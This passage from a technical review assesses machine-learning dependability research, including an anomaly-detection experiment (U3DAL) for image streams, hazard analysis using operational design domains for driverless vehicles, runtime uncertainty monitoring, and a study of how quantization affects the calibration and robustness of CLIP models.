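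They compared U3DAL with two standard anomaly detectors. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate a point from the others. Local Outlier Factor compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The table shows how many anomalies each method flagged with 4,000 training images, with U3DAL set to U = 0.7 and D = 0.5.

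| How the algorithm chose images to label | Isolation Forest | Local Outlier Factor | U3DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 23 | 33 | 122 |
| By uncertainty | 38 | 35 | 108 |
| By distance | 44 | 44 | 104 |

U3DAL flagged two to five times as many anomalies as the other methods, but its best result was 122 of 759, about 16%.

The experiment by Rajendran and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that U3DAL outperforms the two older methods. They counted flags only among the anomalies and did not report how many ordinary images each method flagged, so a detector that flagged every image would have scored a perfect 759. All three methods can be made more or less sensitive, and the paper gives no sensitivity settings for the older two, so U3DAL may simply have flagged more images of every kind.

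The choice of thresholds has the same weakness. The researchers tried 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for each of U and D and found that U = 0.7 with D = 0.5 worked best. But this was the loosest combination they tried, and raising U or lowering D can only add flags. The strictest combination, U = 0.5 with D = 0.7, flagged 56 anomalies. Without a count of false alarms, readers can't tell which setting is better.

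When anomalies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 images in a stream of 10,000 are anomalous, and a detector flags 16% of those and 1% of the ordinary ones. It will raise 16 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If it also flagged 16% of the ordinary images, a flagged image would be no more likely to be anomalous than any other.

The researchers also did not check whether the images that U3DAL flagged were misclassified, though an image counts as an unknown unknown only if the classifier is wrong about it. With 4,000 randomly chosen training images, the classifier was right on 11.8% of the anomalies, or about 90 images. Even if U3DAL had flagged all of these, 32 of its 122 flags would have been on real errors. The true share is probably much higher, but it may be below the 88% expected from a random sample of the anomalies, because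 correct answers tend to be confident ones.

The bar for "confident" was also low. If entropies ranged from complete certainty to an even split among the 15 classes, a prediction that gave 55% to one class and divided the rest evenly would fall just below the 0.7 threshold and count as confident. The classifier was also weak, getting only 51.6% of the ordinary validation images right. Many of its errors must have been on ordinary images, and the experiment did not test whether U3DAL could find those.

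Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. All three ways of choosing images started with the same 1,000 labelled images and the same reported accuracy, yet U3DAL flagged 35, 55 and 48 anomalies at that point. The final counts, from 104 to 122, are no further apart, and Rajendran and colleagues consider the differences between the three methods mostly insignificant.

### From flagging to correcting

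U3DAL's thresholds are fixed, which makes them a poor fit for a stream whose contents change. A month later, the same four researchers addressed this problem in *Stream-Based Active Learning with Adaptive Uncertainty and Diversity Thresholds* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023). They adjusted both thresholds according to how many images the algorithm had recently selected, so that it requested neither too many labels nor too few. On two simple image collections, of handwritten digits and of clothing, this matched the baseline's performance with fewer training images, and they found fixed thresholds deficient. The aim was to save labels, so the result does not show that adaptive thresholds would catch more unknown unknowns.

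These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because current vision models start with far richer features than a small MobileNet classifier trained on a few thousand photographs. U3DAL's 16% is therefore no guide to how the method would do today. Other groups have continued to work on active learning with unfamiliar data. *CUAL* (Rios and colleagues, 2024) deals with data streams that contain entirely new classes, when people can label very few images. People label uncertain images that seem to belong to a new class, and the system uses its own most certain predictions as labels for other images. This produces more training data from the same number of human labels, but a confident mistake could enter that data without anyone checking it. A check like U3DAL's might be useful there if it raised few false alarms.

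In *CLEVER*, Lee, Birr and colleagues (2025) applied stream-based active learning to a real robot, which they believe nobody had done before. When the robot's perception fails, the system asks a person for help and uses their instructions to adapt the network while the robot is in use, whereas U3DAL only counted suspicious images. The team tested the system in a user study and in experiments with a humanoid robot and deformable objects. The approach depends on the system detecting its own failures, and it is most likely to miss confident errors.

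## Hazard analysis, run-time dependability and compressed models

A network's confident error harms someone only if the rest of the vehicle acts on it, and the amount of harm depends on the surroundings. Several of Mraidha's papers from 2022 and 2023 therefore cover the whole system and its operating conditions. In a 2025 study, Mraidha and four colleagues measure how a network's own reliability changes when engineers compress it to fit a small computer.

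### From operating conditions to hazards

Hazard analysis, the systematic search for situations in which a system could cause harm, often starts from faults. For example, an engineer asks what a car would do if a wheel sensor failed. *Supporting Safety Assessment of Autonomous Systems with Papyrus for Robotics* (Adedjouma, 2023) adds the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken.

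Suppose a driverless shuttle travelling at 40 km/h detects a pedestrian 18 metres ahead and takes half a second to react. On a dry road, it brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in about 16 metres. On a wet road, it can brake at only 4 m/s², needs 21 metres and hits the pedestrian, although every part has worked as designed. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins calls such a combination of a hazard and an operational situation a hazardous event.

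To search for these events, engineers need a description of the situations the system will meet. This description, called the operational design domain, covers the roads, weather, traffic and times of day for which they designed the system. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely within these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions. The shuttle's operator could limit it to 30 km/h in rain, and at that speed it would stop within 13 metres.

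*Chokri Mraidha* lists a 2022 paper, *Using Operational Design Domain in Hazard Identification for Automated Systems*. Adedjouma, one of its co-authors, describes a process of this kind for self-driving cars. Engineers first specify the operational design domain. From it they derive logical scenarios, which give ranges (a speed of 20 to 50 km/h, a pedestrian 10 to 60 metres away), and then concrete scenarios with exact values. The driving simulator CARLA runs the concrete scenarios with the vehicle's software. The last step extracts accidents and injuries from the simulations and estimates the risk. Ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, which is too many to write by hand.

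The process can still miss a hazard if the description leaves out a condition such as low sun, because no scenario will then include it. Adedjouma also warns that many simulators are too crude to test a trained perception system. Their images are not realistic enough, and they represent a perception failure as a period in which the car perceives nothing, which does not cover errors such as a network reporting a red light as green.

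The concept of an operational design domain comes from the car industry. *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* proposes a risk-based definition that engineers could use for other kinds of machine.

### A vocabulary with rules

A plain list of conditions allows impossible combinations, such as a drone that has landed and is flying at 50 metres. An ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, can exclude these. If it defines "landed" and "flying" as incompatible, a program can reject the scenario before anyone simulates it. *An Ontological Approach for the Dependability Analysis of Automated Systems* (Ollier, Adedjouma and colleagues, 2023), which lists Mraidha last of four authors, applies ontologies to dependability analysis.

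Eclipse's *Ontology Language for Dependability of Automated Systems* (OLDAS) is probably part of the same work. It extends Papyrus, the modelling tool to which Mraidha's laboratory contributes. The developers modified an existing general ontology to prevent logical contradictions in descriptions of a system's operation. They give examples of using OLDAS to specify a system, identify hazards and design a run-time monitor.

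Because all these tasks share one vocabulary, "wet road" means the same thing in the hazard analysis and in the monitor. If the analysis finds that the shuttle cannot stop in time at 40 km/h on a wet road, the monitor can check for exactly that combination. However, a consistent vocabulary can still be incomplete, and a reasoning program will not detect that low sun is missing from it.

### Supervision during operation

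Dynamic dependability management means monitoring, during operation, whether a system can still deliver its service at an acceptable risk. *Skeptical Dynamic Dependability Management for Automated Systems* (Arnez, Ollier and colleagues, 2022), which Mraidha co-wrote, applies the idea to automated systems. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023), a related paper that Mraidha did not co-write, gives a good reason for scepticism. It points out that only some of the networks in a navigation system estimate their own uncertainty, and that designers typically ignore how uncertainty passes from one component to the next.

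Suppose a drone's perception network estimates that a gate is 10 metres ahead. The estimate may be accurate to within 10 centimetres or only to within 2 metres, but if the planning component receives just "10 metres", it will choose the same speed either way. Bayesian deep learning treats a network's internal numbers as uncertain, so the network produces a range of answers instead of one. A planner that receives this range can slow the drone down when the range is wide. In the group's work on drones, a supervisor accounts for uncertainty from perception through planning to control.

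Researchers elsewhere have since used hazard analysis and fault trees to identify the environmental conditions that matter most, then included those conditions in the uncertainty estimate (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*). With such a method, fog could raise the estimate even if the network remained confident.

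CEA advertised a doctoral project that would go further by revising the safety argument itself as data arrived from the system in operation. The project was to begin in October 2023, with Mraidha as the contact. This approach would suit a system that continues to learn, but someone would have to decide who approves a revised argument before the system relies on it.

A supervisor can make good use of a network's confidence only if that confidence indicates reasonably well when the network is likely to be wrong. The network must also fit on the vehicle's computer, and the usual way of shrinking it may change how reliable its confidence is.

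### Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in vision-language models such as CLIP. Its original title, from September 2025, was *Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?* CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's list with those for short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can therefore use a new set of classes without further training, which is called zero-shot classification.

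Networks like these commonly store each number in 32 bits. Quantization rounds each number to one of a small set of values: 256 values with eight bits, 64 with six and 16 with four. Leaving out an offset and the limits at either end, the rounded value is

$$\hat{x} = s \times \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

where s is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose a four-bit scheme covers −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. It stores 0.34 as 0.3, a small error. If a single outlier of 8 forces the scheme to cover −7 to 8 in steps of 1, it stores 0.34 as 0.

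Some methods round the numbers of a finished model. Others then train the model a little further with the rounding in place, so that it can adapt. Rotation reduces outliers by multiplying the numbers by a matrix that spreads a large value over many dimensions. A later operation can reverse the rotation. An outlier of 8 spread evenly over 64 dimensions becomes 1 in each, so the gaps between rounded values can be much smaller.

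The researchers applied 16 methods to ten models. They used eight, six or four bits for the weights (the numbers a network learns) and always eight for the activations (its intermediate results). They compressed either the image network alone or both networks. With three random seeds and three sources of image-caption pairs for adapting the models, this gave 8,640 compressed versions. Each version went through about 82 tests, for a total of 708,480 evaluation runs. Because all the runs come from the same ten models, they are only weak evidence of how another model would behave.

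Failure rates varied widely between methods. Bouguerra and colleagues counted a run as a failure if accuracy fell by more than 5% relative to the original model. Methods that only round a finished model failed in 44.1% of runs, while methods that train it further failed in 25.0%. The simplest rounding method failed in 62.0% of runs, but rotation before rounding cut this to 5.6%. Runs that combined rotation with trained step sizes had no failures.

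### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model makes predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error averages the gaps over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of predictions at each. If 600 predictions have a gap of 10 points and 400 have a gap of 5, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

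Of 20,160 eight-bit runs, nearly 40% had a lower calibration error than the original model, and 8.5% were also more accurate. In roughly three runs out of ten, calibration improved but accuracy did not. Such an improvement may be worth little, because a model that gives a 10% probability to each of ten equally common classes is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than guessing.

Compression often improved the calibration of models trained on curated data, but it raised calibration error by 49% for models trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection of web images. Compressing the text network as well, without further training, raised the error by 98%. Compression methods that included further training reduced the average error by 5%.

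Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that the curated models improved because rounding noise reduces overconfidence. But they also report that models trained on WIT, one of the curated collections, started out underconfident, while the LAION models were overconfident. If rounding noise reduces overconfidence, it should have helped the LAION models, but they got worse.

They also adjusted the single number that converts a model's similarity scores into confidence. This reduced the average calibration error of fully compressed models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. The originals were not adjusted, so the comparison does not show that compression caused the lower error. The result is still useful to engineers because the adjustment takes little effort and repairs much of the damage to calibration.

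### Unfamiliar images, noise and misleading backgrounds

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The tests used a score, such as the model's highest class probability, to distinguish images in one dataset from images in another. The researchers measured success by the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. This measure penalises false alarms, unlike the count of flagged images in the U3DAL experiment.

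Detection scores improved most for ConvNeXt, whose image network uses convolutions, which process an image in small patches. Its score rose by between 2.5% and 18.3%, depending on the method. Most other models' scores changed by no more than about 3% in either direction. These figures cover only "successful" eight-bit runs, in which accuracy on familiar images fell by less than 2%, a condition that excluded 52% of the runs. With all the eight-bit runs included, the change in ConvNeXt's score ranged from a loss of 2.6% to a gain of 0.1%.

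Leaving the inaccurate versions out of the results makes some practical sense, because a team can measure accuracy before installing a model and discard the bad ones. But accuracy and detection were almost perfectly correlated in this study (r = 0.994), so selecting accurate runs also selects good detectors. The filtered results therefore overstate the benefit of quantization in general, though they describe what a careful team might get from a version that passed its tests.

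Robustness to artificial damage also improved. When the researchers added noise or blur to images, or altered their brightness or contrast, the successful compressed models did 8.9% better on average than the originals, relative to their performance on undamaged images. They did slightly worse on harder photographs, drawings and other changes of style. Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that compression helps with noise but hurts with changes of content or style. However, the tests of artificial damage used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, while the tests of style changes used ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. The researchers also found that low-resolution collections benefit more from quantization, so the choice of images may explain some of the difference.

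Spurious correlations are accidental cues, such as snow in the background of most photographs of wolves. To test for them, the researchers used photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings and calculated the relative gap in accuracy:

$$\frac{A_{usual} - A_{unusual}}{A_{usual}}$$

If a model gets 80% right in usual surroundings and 60% in unusual ones, the gap is 25% relative to the first figure. If compression lowers these figures to 78% and 56%, the gap grows to 28.2%, an increase of 3.2 points. The table shows the increases that Bouguerra and colleagues measured, in percentage points.

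| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Rounding with further training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with trained step sizes | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

With rotation, the changes at eight and six bits were not statistically significant. At four bits, every method made the problem worse. This matters for the shuttle because a model that relies on background would fail when a pedestrian is in an unusual place. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the change if most of its photographs showed pedestrians on pavements.

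The reported effects on social bias are milder. Bouguerra and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by Slyman and colleagues, who found small and generally non-significant increases in unfair bias after quantizing CLIP. Two of the methods Slyman and colleagues tested left the activations uncompressed, so their test was less demanding.

### Why rounding might help

The proposed explanation is that rounding removes fine distinctions and leaves coarse ones. Singular value decomposition can rank the directions in which a model's image representations vary, from most variation to least. The researchers associate the top directions with broad features such as overall shape, and the lower ones with texture, fine detail and noise.

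Rounding errors do the most damage in directions where the original variation is small. An error with a variance of 1 is a hundredth as strong as the signal in a direction with a variance of 100, but twice as strong as the signal in a direction with a variance of 0.5. The model would then have to rely more on broad features, which could make it less sensitive to noise but also less able to tell a wolf from its snowy background.

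Two measurements support this account. Across the models, the ratio of signal to rounding error fell steadily from the top directions to the lower ones. The researchers then recalculated the directions for the compressed versions of one CLIP model and classified images using only some of those directions. The compressed versions were more accurate than the original when using the top eight directions, but less accurate when using those beyond the 64th.

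The rotation results also fit this explanation, since rotation preserved more of the signal in the middle directions and increased reliance on backgrounds the least. But rotation changes the model in other ways that could also explain those results. A better test, which the study does not include, would remove the lower directions from an uncompressed model and check whether calibration and resistance to noise improve while performance on unusual backgrounds falls. The study's link between low-ranked directions and fine visual detail also rests mainly on earlier research, and brightness changes, which neither add nor remove much fine detail, do not fit the explanation very well.

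How much quantization a model can tolerate seems to depend on its spare capacity. Models that lost the most accuracy when some of their weights were deleted at random also tended to lose the most from simple quantization (r = 0.91). A small model trained on carefully filtered data did better on this measure than a larger one trained on LAION.

### Simulated compression and real hardware

The researchers simulated the quantization by rounding each number, immediately converting it back to full precision, and then doing the arithmetic as usual. They checked that the eight-bit versions contained no more than 256 distinct values. Simulation let them apply the same methods to every model, including at six bits, for which current graphics processors have no native arithmetic. But the reliability results may change on a real device, where calculations can overflow or the software may combine layers.

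The simulation gave no speed gain, so they separately timed CLIP with existing eight-bit software on an RTX 3090 graphics card. For one version of the model, memory use fell from 358 to 180 megabytes, but the time per batch of images rose from 19.6 to 81.1 milliseconds. For a more demanding version, the time rose from 12.3 to 90.9 milliseconds. Speed gains will need hardware and software designed for low-precision arithmetic. On a system like this one, a network compressed to save memory would need four to seven times as much processor time, which could make other tasks miss their deadlines.
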